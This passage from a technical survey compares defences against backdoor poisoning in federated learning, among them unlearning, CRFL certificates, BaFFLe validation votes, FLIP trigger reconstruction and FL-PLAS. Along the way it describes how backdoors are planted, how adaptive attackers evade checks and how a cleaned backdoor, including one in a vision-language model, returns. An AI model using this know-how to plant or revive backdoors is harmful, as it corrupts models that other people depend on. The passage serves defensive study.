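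$$d = g_{\text{tar}}-\frac{\max(0,\langle g_{\text{tar}},g_{\text{ref}}\rangle)}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

A small step along $d$ makes the model worse on the client's data but, to a first approximation, not on the artificial images.

The remaining clients then restore lost accuracy by training only the last part of the network, which turns features into class predictions. The server still averages their updates with FedAvg, but it then removes any component that points back towards the old model from the average before applying it.

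On non-IID CIFAR-10 with ten clients, FedCARE and retraining both reached an ASR of 0%. Clean accuracy was 79.42% for FedCARE and 80.01% for retraining, but FedCARE took 200 seconds and retraining took 7,892. Only one of five other unlearning methods also reached 0%. FedEraser left an ASR of 12.6%, compared with 1.1% in the easier test by Zhao and colleagues, where clients had similar data.

The restrictions on recovery were essential. When Li and colleagues replaced them with ordinary FedAvg training, the ASR rose to 45.8%, even though the client with the backdoor had left and the others had no triggered images. Training only the last part of the network, without the server's filter, still left an ASR of 20.7%. This is probably because reversing a client's training can suppress a backdoor without destroying the features behind it, and ordinary training then restores the backdoor by pulling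 the model back towards its old weights. The backdoor did not return when Wu and colleagues followed subtraction with further training by honest clients, which left ASRs close to those of retrained models. Whether a server can safely return to its usual rule after unlearning may therefore depend on how it erased the client.

A server that honours deletion requests also has to consider who makes them. Ng and colleagues warn that malicious clients may use these requests to weaken a model, for instance by removing data from a class the model needs. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Badfu* that a legitimate-looking unlearning request can activate a backdoor in the global model.

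## Changing the global model between rounds

A server can also clean the global model while training is still going on, after every round or every few rounds. The aggregation rule's code stays the same, but its inputs change, because clients compute their next updates from the cleaned model. With $C$ for the cleaning step, and each update written as a function of the model that the client received, one round is

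$$w_{t+1} = C\big(w_t+\eta\,A(\Delta_1(w_t),\dots,\Delta_n(w_t))\big).$$

Some rules are more sensitive than others to this change. Suppose the server adds random noise to the global model and each client's training undoes part of it, so that all the updates share a component. In a model with two weights, let an honest client send (1, 0) and a malicious client send (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of zero. If undoing the noise adds (2, 2) to both, they become (3, 2) and (2, 3), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.92. A rule based on detecting unusual directions would then be less able to distinguish them. Krum's scores would stay the same because the distance between the updates has not changed. Real clients would undo the noise unevenly, so the size of the effect on a given rule has to be measured.

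### CRFL

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, combine noise during training with a vote when the model is used, and prove a guarantee for the result. In each round the server does three things:

1. It averages the updates, giving client $i$ a weight $p_i$, and adds the average to the global model to get $w_t$.
2. If the whole model is longer than a bound $\rho_t$, it shrinks the model to that length.
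3. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and sends the result to the clients.

The second and third steps are

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{w_t}{\max(1,\lVert w_t\rVert/\rho_t)}+\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2 I).$$

CRFL limits the length of the model itself, not of each update, so the bound has to grow as the model learns. For handwritten digits, the bound in round $t$ was $2+0.1t$. After the last round, the server clips the model but adds no noise.

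At test time, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model $w_T$ and runs each input through all of them. The answer is the class with the most votes, which estimates

$$h_s(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\epsilon}\big[h(w_T+\epsilon;\,x)=c\big],$$

where $h$ is the ordinary classifier. If the winner's lead is too small to be statistically reliable, the procedure abstains. The vote makes each prediction about 1,000 times as expensive, which would be a serious problem for a model that runs on phones.

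### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate applies to one input at a time. It guarantees that the vote gives the same answer as it would have given if the attackers had trained on clean data, provided that the change they made to each poisoned example is shorter than a certified radius. The answer can still be wrong, since the clean model may make the same mistake. For $R$ attackers with identical settings, the radius is

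$$\mathrm{RAD}=\frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta_c\,q\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{2\prod_{t>t_a}\big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\big)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The attack happens in round $t_a$, when the noise level is $\sigma$. Each attacker has aggregation weight $p$, takes $\tau$ local steps with learning rate $\eta_c$, poisons a share $q$ of its examples and scales its update by $\gamma$. The constant $L$ limits how much a change to an example can change the gradient, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

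The default settings for handwritten digits are 20 clients, one attacker, 5% poisoned examples and a scale factor of 10. With vote shares of 70% and 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Adding a second attacker halves the radius, while raising the scale factor to 100 instead reduces it to 0.13. The trigger in the experiments had a length of only 0.1. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, turning four pixels from black to white is a change of length 2, which this certificate would not cover.

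Each factor in the formula's product represents one round after the attack and is less than one, so in theory the radius grows without limit as clean rounds accumulate. But at the default noise level, $\rho_t$ is at least 200 times $\sigma_t$, and each factor differs from one by less than $10^{-8000}$. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of growth in their experiments to numerical issues, but even with exact arithmetic, the growth would be negligible over any realistic number of rounds. If $\sigma_t$ were as large as $\rho_t$, the factor would be 0.68, but the noise on each weight would be about as large as the maximum norm allowed for the whole model.

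The proof assumes a weighted average with fixed weights, so it covers both versions of FedAvg when all clients take part in every round. It also assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, and that all attackers attack in the same single round and train honestly in the others. The paper gives a value of $L$ only for logistic regression, a single-layer model, which all the experiments use. This value accounts for changes to an image's pixels but not to its label. The attackers in the experiments changed both, so the reported radii don't account for the relabelling.

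Xie and colleagues also tested CRFL with RFA, a robust rule that gives outlying updates little weight, and the certified radii were much larger than with FedAvg. They attribute this to the attacker's small weight $p$ in the formula. But the theorem compares a backdoored run with a clean one and uses the same weights for both. RFA calculates its weights from the updates, so they would differ between the two runs. The problem is worse with Krum, which switches suddenly between clients. The server can run CRFL after any of these rules, but the proof supports the guarantee only for FedAvg.

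### What the experiments measured

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on handwritten digits, a larger set of handwritten characters with 50 clients, and loan records. They certified between 5,000 and 10,000 test examples per dataset. Their main measure was certified accuracy, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly with at least a given radius. They did not report the ASR, which makes CRFL hard to compare with most other defences.

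More noise during training raised the largest certified radius but lowered accuracy. More attackers, more poisoned data or a larger scale factor shrank the radius, as the formula predicts. Longer training improved certified accuracy, probably because a better model produces larger voting margins. In a separate test, one attacker struck once, in round 20, 40 or 60. The distance between the backdoored model and a model from a clean run then shrank as training continued. This fits the theory, but the test did not include repeated attacks.

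CRFL can also lose a lot of accuracy under attacks meant to reduce it. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that under one such attack on CIFAR-10, CRFL's accuracy was 67.6% with 5% malicious clients and 28.2% with 15%.

### Weak noise

Adding noise without the vote takes less computation but provides no certificate. Sun and colleagues clipped each update to a length of 5, which did not stop their attack. Adding a small amount of Gaussian noise then reduced the backdoor further, with little effect on the main task. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure gives it as the standard deviation. The noise would be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance.

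Dao and colleagues classify this defence as "after aggregation", together with CRFL. The label fits the noise, because adding it to the average or to the new global model gives the same result when the step size is one. But the clipping acts on individual updates before the server averages them, so a server can use only the noise if the aggregation rule and its inputs must stay unchanged.

Noise alone may do very little against a backdoor. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection for oilfield networks, clipping alone and noise alone both left the ASR of an ordinary backdoor at 99%. Combining them at a higher noise level cut the ASR by 85 percentage points, so about one triggered attack in seven still passed as normal traffic. It also lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all classes equally, by 0.029. The trimmed mean did better than this combination.

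The right amount of noise also depends on the task. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. People often call clipping with added noise "weak differential privacy", but *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) explains that this method does not protect privacy, because the formal privacy loss over many rounds is very large.

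### Robust knowledge distillation

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, rebuild the global model every round instead of adding noise to it. Their method, RKD, works as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's trained model and the current global model.
2. It clusters these scores with HDBSCAN, the algorithm FLAME uses, and keeps the cluster with the highest average similarity.
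3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the models in that cluster and drops any model too far from it.
4. It averages the remaining models to get a starting point for the new global model.
5. It runs unlabelled images through the remaining models, averages their outputs and trains the new global model to match them.

The server then sends the new model to the clients it considers honest. The others either continue training their own old copies or receive the global model with a tiny amount of noise added. Accuracy was nearly the same with both options.

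RKD keeps the cluster closest to the current global model, whatever its size, so unlike FLAME it can work when most clients are malicious. Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD against five attacks, using 30 clients with non-IID data and making 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients malicious. They report accuracy above 80% and an ASR below 17%.

In an ablation, removing distillation left the ASR low but made accuracy about 20% lower. Without the clustering and the median, distillation still protected the model when 20% of clients were malicious, but protection dropped sharply at 40%. The selection steps therefore provide most of the security, and distillation mainly recovers the accuracy lost by averaging a few very different models.

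Using the current global model as the reference also makes the early rounds very important. With 30 clients, the minimum cluster size falls by one each round from 6 to 2, where it stays from the fifth round on. In a test with 40% malicious clients, this schedule kept the ASR low, while a constant minimum of 2 led to a high ASR. The two settings are identical after the fourth round, so the difference in ASR must come from the first four rounds. A backdoor accepted early probably becomes part of the reference, which makes malicious models look more similar to the global model than honest ones do.

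RKD changes more than the global model between rounds. It selects which models to average, retrains the result and may withhold it from some clients. It also needs unlabelled images equal to 16% of the training data, almost six times what an average client holds in these tests. An operator who wants to keep FedAvg would keep only the averaging in step 4.

### A toy model of reinsertion

Cleaning between rounds has to compete with attackers who can plant the backdoor again. A toy model, which is not based on measurements, helps to compare different times for cleaning. Suppose that malicious clients add a strength $a$ to the backdoor every round and that cleaning leaves a fraction $r$ of whatever is there. If $s_t$ is the strength after cleaning in round $t$, then

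$$s_t=r(s_{t-1}+a), \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad s=\frac{ra}{1-r}.$$

With $a=1$ and $r=0.2$, the strength after cleaning is 0.2 in the first round, 0.24 in the second and 0.248 in the third, and it settles at 0.25. By then, the strength just before each cleaning is 1.25. Cleaning every round therefore keeps the backdoor weak but never removes it while the attackers remain.

The table shows the strength after ten rounds under different schedules.

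| Schedule | Strength after round 10 |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 10 |
| Clean once, after round 10 | 2 |
| Clean once, after round 5; attackers stay | 6 |
| Clean once, after round 5; attackers excluded from then on | 1 |
| Clean every round | 0.25 |

Cleaning once midway through training is a poor choice if the attackers stay, because they have five more rounds to rebuild the backdoor. Cleaning every round looks best, but it uses ten cleanings instead of one. If the server ran all ten at the end and each left a fifth of the remaining backdoor, the strength would fall to about a millionth. In practice, whatever survives the first cleaning probably resists the next ones too, and repeated cleaning may damage the model with no later training to repair it.

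The best time to clean the model therefore depends on how people use it. If nobody uses it until training has finished, cleaning at the end gives the attackers no chance to respond. If people use each new version while training continues, the server has to clean every version it releases. Cleaning every round also works well against attackers who take part only occasionally. In the example, the backdoor's strength is 0.2 after a single malicious round and falls to 0.0016 three rounds later.

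The assumption that $r$ is constant is the weakest part of the model. Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned the global model on 2,000 clean images and removed a simple backdoor planted by one malicious client out of 20. When that client instead planted a backdoor designed to survive cleaning, the ASR after the same fine-tuning was 87%. They argue that removal works best on backdoors that change the model only slightly, so $r$ should rise with the strength of the attack. At $r=0.8$ the toy backdoor settles at 4 after cleaning, 16 times its level at $r=0.2$.

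The model also leaves out the effect of honest updates, which weaken a backdoor at a rate that depends on the attack. Published data on this are incomplete. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoor attacks, found that 12 of 19 studies reported no period with only honest training.

### Backdoors that return

Recent evidence suggests a backdoor can be easier to restore than to plant. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) cleaned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, then trained it on 10 to 500 new poisoned examples. After cleaning with Fine-Pruning or another existing method, as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

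An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without changing the weights again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) did this in cleaned models by altering the triggered inputs, which raised the attack success rate by 66% on average. The altered inputs had little effect on models that never had a backdoor, so the cleaned models must have kept part of the backdoor.

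Both papers studied models trained in one place, where no updates from honest clients counteract the poisoned examples. The results still matter for the toy model because they suggest that $a$ can be larger after a superficial cleaning than at the start. Neither paper tested this directly by cleaning a federated model, keeping the malicious clients in training and recording the ASR after each round.

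In federated learning, a backdoor can also return without any attacker, as it did in the FedCARE experiments. The toy model leaves out this possibility. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already described in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* how models revert when training resumes after unlearning.

Their solution works at the client. Let $w_0$ be the old model and $g_i$ the gradient from client $i$, which the server will subtract. If $g_i$ has a positive inner product with $w_t-w_0$, the step would move the model back towards $w_0$. The client then removes that component,

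$$g_i' = g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,\,w_t-w_0\rangle}{\lVert w_t-w_0\rVert^2}\,(w_t-w_0),$$

and rescales the result to the original length. Unlike FedCARE's correction at the server, this one lets the server average the new gradients with unmodified FedAvg. But it depends on clients following instructions, and a malicious client could simply skip it.

Further honest training can bring a backdoor back, but it can also help erase one. According to *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), poisoned examples usually conflict with the remaining clients' data, so fine-tuning on that data helps to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning may leave the influence of a departing client's ordinary data in place, because that data often agrees with the rest. Honest training can therefore restore old features while correcting the labels attached to them, and the attack success rate measured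 just after a cleaning may not last once training resumes.

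## Checks and repairs carried out by clients

Clients have labelled data of the kind the model will face in use, which the server usually lacks. Federated pruning and SCRUB-FL use this data for neuron rankings and generators, but the server still does most of the repair. In other methods, clients do more of the defence themselves. In BaFFLe, they judge each new global model and vote on whether to keep it. In FLIP and client-side patching, they train the model to ignore likely triggers. In FL-PLAS, they keep part of the model local, so it is never combined with other clients' models.

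### BaFFLe: a vote on every round

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, add a validation step to the end of each round.

1. The server averages the updates as usual, which gives a candidate for the new global model.
2. It picks validating clients at random, ten in the experiments, and sends them the candidate together with the last $\ell+1$ models it accepted.
3. Each validating client runs all of these models on its own data and records their errors class by class.
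4. It votes to reject the candidate if the errors have changed in an unusual way.
5. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and starts the next round from the previous global model. Otherwise it keeps the candidate.

For each class $y$, the client records two error rates. One, $e_y^{\text{out}}$, is the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but receive another label. The other, $e_y^{\text{in}}$, is the share that belong elsewhere but receive the label $y$. For two successive models $f$ and $f'$, it calculates the changes

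$$v_y=\big(e_y^{\text{out}}(f)-e_y^{\text{out}}(f'),\ \ e_y^{\text{in}}(f)-e_y^{\text{in}}(f')\big).$$

With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives 20 numbers. The client treats these as a point and calculates its local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the point is with how isolated its neighbours are. If the factor for the newest step is above the average for recently accepted steps, the client votes to reject. The method assumes that honest training changes the errors gradually, while a new backdoor disturbs one or two classes on data the attacker has never seen.

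The attacker in the tests planted its backdoor in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, so the trigger was a natural feature of the image, not an added pattern. On FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients, the attacker relabelled an entire class, and every validating client detected the change. The table gives results for $q=5$ when only clients voted and they held 90% of the CIFAR-10 data and 99% of the FEMNIST data.

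| Earlier steps compared ($\ell$) | CIFAR-10, good rounds rejected (%) | CIFAR-10, attacks missed (%) | FEMNIST, good rounds rejected (%) | FEMNIST, attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With $\ell=20$, the clients detected every attack on both datasets and rejected fewer than 5% of good rounds, regardless of how the data was divided between clients and server. When the server ran the same check alone on its own data, it rejected between 11% and 19% of good CIFAR-10 rounds, so the clients' data helped. But Andreina and colleagues chose $\ell=20$ after seeing these results. An operator has no known attacks to tune $\ell$ on, and $\ell=10$ would have missed every attack on FEMNIST without any visible sign of failure. Each setting also covers only 15 attacks, three in each of five runs, and detecting all 15 is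 compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the check and adjusted its update until it passed on the attacker's own data. The clients missed 11% of these attacks under one split of the data and none under two others. When the server checked alone, it missed a third of them under two of the three splits. It is hard for an attacker to prepare for validators whose data it cannot see.

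### Dishonest voters

A malicious validator can vote against good models to block training, or vote for poisoned ones. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ validators are malicious, a share $e$ of the honest ones fail to notice a poisoned model, and honest validators never reject a good one. The quorum then has to satisfy

$$m<q\le(1-e)(n-m).$$

The left side stops malicious validators from blocking training on their own, and the right side leaves enough honest votes to reject a poisoned model. False alarms from honest validators would raise the left side further.

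In the adaptive tests, up to half of the validators missed an attack, from which Andreina and colleagues calculate that ten validators can include up to 3.33 malicious ones. Because votes are whole numbers, the limit is two. With three malicious validators, the quorum $q$ has to be at least 4, but the seven honest ones would cast only 3.5 votes to reject on average. With two, a quorum of 3 or 4 works. The quorum of 5 used in the main tests leaves no margin when half of the honest validators miss an attack, since a single malicious validator lowers the expected number of votes to reject to 4.5. These limits are calculated and were not tested with dishonest voters. Random selection can also easily exceed them. If 20% of a large client population is malicious, about a third of randomly drawn groups of ten contain three or more malicious clients.

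### Rejection does not clean the model

BaFFLe only decides whether to accept a change to the global model. If the model already contains a backdoor, the old and new versions both have it and the difference between their errors is close to zero, so the check would accept one poisoned model after another. Andreina and colleagues switched the check on only at round 530, after unopposed attacks in rounds 100 and 300. Those early backdoors had already faded, within a single round on CIFAR-10, because the model was still changing quickly. A backdoor can last much longer in a mature model, as it did under FedAvg in BackFed.

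A slow attack could also be harder to catch than the sudden ones in these tests, since each round would change the errors only slightly. The check suits backdoors with natural triggers. An added pattern that never appears in the validators' data may barely change their per-class errors. Andreina and colleagues conjecture that other checks would work for other kinds of backdoor.

Rejecting a round also discards the honest updates in it, which is a problem when attacks are frequent. In BackFed's setting, only about a third of rounds were free of attackers, so a perfect detector would discard the other two thirds of the training.

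BaFFLe's validators examine only global models, so it can run with any aggregation rule and does not need individual updates. It does need clients with labelled data and enough bandwidth to receive old models, about 200 megabytes per participating client per round, or 20 with compression. The tests used only plain averaging, so whether BaFFLe remains effective with other rules is an open question. Krum, for example, uses one client's update each round, so with non-IID data the per-class errors could jump depending on which update it selects. Validators might then reject good rounds, or treat large jumps as normal and miss a backdoor.

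### FLIP: training against reconstructed triggers

Instead of voting against a poisoned model, honest clients can try to repair it through their ordinary updates. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have each honest client do the following:

1. It takes the global model it has received and searches for a small patch that makes the model mistake its images of one class for another.
2. It adds the patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains on these images together with the originals.
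3. It sends its update, and the server averages all the updates as before.
4. When someone uses the finished model, the model gives no answer if its confidence in the top class is below a threshold.

A patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly it covers the image, and a pattern $\delta$. For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the client minimises

$$H\big(f_w(x'),t\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\delta,$$

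where $H$ is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. A class that a tiny patch can reach from everywhere is a likely attacker's target.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, too many to search in every round. The client therefore starts with one general patch per target class, uses these to estimate which pairs are worth pursuing, and stores the estimates for the next time the server selects it. If it has more than five images of both classes in a pair, it trains in both directions. Otherwise it trains only in the direction for which it has images. When data is non-IID, clients therefore defend different class pairs.

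### What FLIP's guarantee covers

The proof assumes FedAvg, one honest client, one malicious client and a single-layer model. It also requires every pixel of the reconstructed trigger to be within a certain distance of the real one. A client that has never seen the real trigger cannot check this.

For a triggered input, let $y$ be the attacker's chosen output and $a_t$ the change that the defence makes to the model's score for class $t$. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the loss without and with the defence, measured against $y$, so that a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. Then

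$$\min_t a_t-a_y\ \le\ L'-L\ \le\ \max_t a_t-a_y.$$

If the defence lowers the score for $y$ by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the loss rises by between 0 and 2. The lower bound cannot be above zero, because the smallest change over all classes cannot exceed the change for $y$. It reaches zero only when the score for $y$ falls the most or rises the least. The bound therefore guarantees at best that the loss on triggered inputs does not fall. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the attack success rate (ASR) falls, which is a stronger claim. The loss can rise while the attacker's class still has the highest score, which is why FLIP also rejects low-confidence answers.

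In a direct test of the proof's setting on handwritten digits, the attack success rate under a repeated attack fell from 63.8% to 4.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.8%.

### FLIP against eight defences

The main comparison used deeper networks and 100 clients with non-IID data. In the repeated attack, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, and the attack began once the model had converged. Both versions of Bulyan first select updates and then discard extreme values coordinate by coordinate. The last two rows come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of FLIP's parts. One uses the hardened training without rejecting low-confidence predictions, and the other rejects them after ordinary training.

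| Defence | ASR, digits (%) | ASR, Fashion-MNIST (%) | ASR, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
| Krum | 0.1 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 40.3 |
| Bulyan with Krum | 94.0 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 68.6 |
| Bulyan with trimmed mean | 100.0 | 99.9 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| RFA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.1 | 79.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
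| Median | 66.0 | 99.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 35.4 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| FLIP | 1.9 | 17.7 | 22.9 | 71.3 |
| FLIP, answering every input | 22.4 | 30.7 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Refusal without hardening | 51.8 | 98.5 | 83.1 | 72.9 |

FLIP did far better than seven of the eight other defences. A ninth, DnC, which appears only in the later version of the paper, left an ASR of 82% on CIFAR-10. Krum did not fail on the digits, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed under this attack. Its ASR there was lower than FLIP's and its clean accuracy was higher (97.6% against 96.6%). Krum also had the lower ASR on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy of 40.3% makes the model nearly useless. The test had four attackers among ten clients, which is more than Krum's guarantee covers.

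The comparison also favours FLIP, because it could refuse low-confidence inputs while the other defences had to answer every input. Without refusals, FLIP had a higher ASR than Krum on all three datasets and a slightly higher one than FLTrust on the digits. Raising the confidence threshold on the digits from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the ASR from 1.9% to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%. On CIFAR-10, refusals alone barely reduced the ASR, so hardening does contribute to the defence.

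Changing the aggregation rule was mostly enough to defend against attackers who each took part in only one round. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight rules brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%, and FLIP brought it to 7.8%. When attackers who knew about FLIP used its reconstruction method in the repeated attack, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues count this attack as ineffective, although an operator might disagree because of the lost accuracy. All the triggers in these tests were fixed patches.

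FLIP does not change the aggregation code, so it can run with any aggregation rule. It does require new software on the clients, and any application that uses the trained model must handle inputs the model declines to classify. Each client needs only the global model and its own labelled images as inputs, but it cannot search for triggers on classes missing from those images. The experiments compared FLIP with all the robust rules in the table but did not test it in combination with any of them.

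### Client-side patching

Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, separates the search for triggers from the repair. In every round, each honest client looks for a small pattern that turns its images of one class into another, much as in FLIP. To save time, it pursues only the easiest target for each class. It keeps the patterns to itself and goes on training normally. After the last round, it adds them to its clean images to form a second dataset $D_p$, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the global model on both sets:

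$$L_{\text{patch}}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}H(f_w(x),y)+\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x',y)\in D_p}H(f_w(x'),y).$$

As with SCRUB-FL, attackers get no later round in which to respond to the repair, but here the patterns never leave the client.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on non-IID handwritten digits with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. Neurotoxin is an attack designed to leave a lasting backdoor. MedianKrum combines the median with Krum, LFighter sorts updates into two groups and discards the denser one, and RoseAgg targets attackers who work together.

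| Defence | Scaled attack (%) | Distributed attack (%) | Neurotoxin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.2 | 83.6 |
| MedianKrum | 98.9 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| FoolsGold | 99.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 99.1 | 0.0 | 98.1 |
| LFighter | 99.1 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| RoseAgg | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Client-side patching | 6.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Patching was the only defence that worked against all three attacks. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST, it kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.4% or below. In most of these tests, clean accuracy was 1 to 2.5 percentage points lower than without a defence. When all clients had similar data, LFighter did slightly better, with an ASR of zero against every attack on both datasets. The tests used only two datasets of small greyscale images and a network of about 165,000 parameters. On larger images with more classes, the search would be much slower and perhaps less reliable.

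Molina-Coronado does not specify what happens to the patched models. If each client keeps its own, the aggregation rule plays no part in the repair, but the server has no clean global model to release, and a client without images of some class has no protection for that class. If the server averages the patched models, malicious clients can take part in that step too. Interface compatibility is easy to achieve in the first case, because patching starts after aggregation has finished, but in the second case the result depends on the aggregation rule. As with FLIP, the experiments compared the method with robust aggregation rules but did not combine them.

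### FL-PLAS: keeping the last layer at home

Other designs try to repair the model that everyone shares. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, share less of it. They divide an image model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, the last layer or layers, which turns the features into a class. Each client trains both parts but sends only the extractor. The server averages the extractors by data size and sends the result back, and each client joins it to its own classifier. With $E_i$ and $C_i$ for the two parts of client $i$'s model,

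$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_i|D_i|\,E_i}{\sum_i|D_i|},\qquad W_i=(\bar E,\,C_i).$$

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took two models that classify handwritten digits, one clean and one with a backdoor, and swapped their extractors and classifiers. Every combination with the backdoored classifier had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, even with the clean extractor. With the clean classifier, the ASR was 10%, the normal level for ten classes without a backdoor. The backdoor therefore seemed to be in the classifier, which led to the idea that a client should be safe if it never accepts anyone else's classifier.

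The main experiments had 100 clients with strongly non-IID data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when 90% of clients were malicious, where no majority-based rule can work. The semantic attack labelled green cars as birds. The edge-case attack used aircraft images of a kind rare in the data.

| Attack | FedAvg (%) | FLTrust (%) | FL-PLAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added trigger, digits | 100 | 10 | 10 |
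| Added trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 11 | 5 |
| Added trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| Semantic, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 85 | 47 |

FL-PLAS matched or beat FLTrust without needing clean data at the server. The edge-case result is an important exception, since the backdoor still worked nearly half the time. This suggests that malicious extractors can do harm through an honest classifier. Clean accuracy under the added-trigger attack was 76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for FedAvg without an attack. It dropped by a similar amount on the digits, where clients shared much less because the classifier made up two of the network's four layers.

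The number of layers that clients share strongly affects the attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised the ASR from 11% to 37%, while accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. An operator cannot see the ASR and could easily choose 12 layers for the small gain in accuracy.

The figures for FL-PLAS are averages over the honest clients' own models, while the other methods are tested on a single global model. FL-PLAS produces no complete global model, so a hospital that joins after training receives an extractor and has to train its own classifier, and a company cannot publish the result as a finished product. The method suits clients that want a good model for their own data, which is also the aim of personalised federated learning.

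Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fairly describe the method as "essentially an aggregation rule". The server can run its averaging code unmodified, but the code receives shorter vectors and its output no longer updates the whole model. FL-PLAS is compatible with FedAvg's interface only in this narrow sense. A server could also apply the median or the trimmed mean to the extractors. Within one round, each shared weight would get the same value as if clients had sent whole models, because both rules treat every coordinate separately. Krum could pick a different client, since its distances would no longer include the classifier. These combinations remain untested, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues averaged the extractors in every experiment and used Krum and FLAME only for comparison.

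### When a robust rule discards the repair

FLIP relies on honest updates to push the global model away from the backdoor. A robust rule may discard these updates as outliers, as the median and the trimmed mean did with the one corrective update in the earlier example. The outcome can change when more clients send corrective updates. Suppose again that positive values of some weight strengthen a backdoor. Two of ten clients are malicious and send 0.3. Honest clients that train as usual send 0.1, and those that harden their training send −0.5.

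| Rule | Four clients harden | Six clients harden |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Median | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Krum, two attackers assumed | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The median and Krum filter out the repair and strengthen the backdoor when four clients do the hardening, but they apply the repair in full and filter out the attackers' updates when six do. A robust rule can make hardening useless or more effective, depending on how many clients do it. Some honest clients may be unable to do it because they run old software or lack the computing power. Even if all honest clients run FLIP, non-IID data leads them to reconstruct different triggers, so only a minority may have a useful correction for any one trigger.

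No one appears to have measured whether robust aggregation rules preserve clients' hardening against trigger backdoors. The nearest test is of adversarial training, which hardens a model against tiny changes to its inputs. In *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), 51 clients with equal shares of data trained this way under several rules. Without attackers, accuracy on altered digits was 90.9% with plain averaging, 92.8% with the trimmed mean, 92.7% with Bulyan and 81.8% with Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, all four were within about a percentage point of each other. Robust rules can therefore preserve hardening when every client trains this way on similar data, though Krum lost some of it on the digits.

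With attackers present, the results were much worse. When 24 of the 51 clients tried to stop the model from learning, accuracy on altered digits under the trimmed mean peaked at 46.2% and then dropped quickly. With 12 attackers, accuracy under Bulyan stayed at 79.0%. Under Krum, a different attack produced a model that seemed robust, with 82.0% accuracy on the standard test, but it scored only 0.3% on a harder one. Zizzo and colleagues did not test backdoors in these experiments or include honest clients that skipped the hardening, so the case in the table above remains unresolved.

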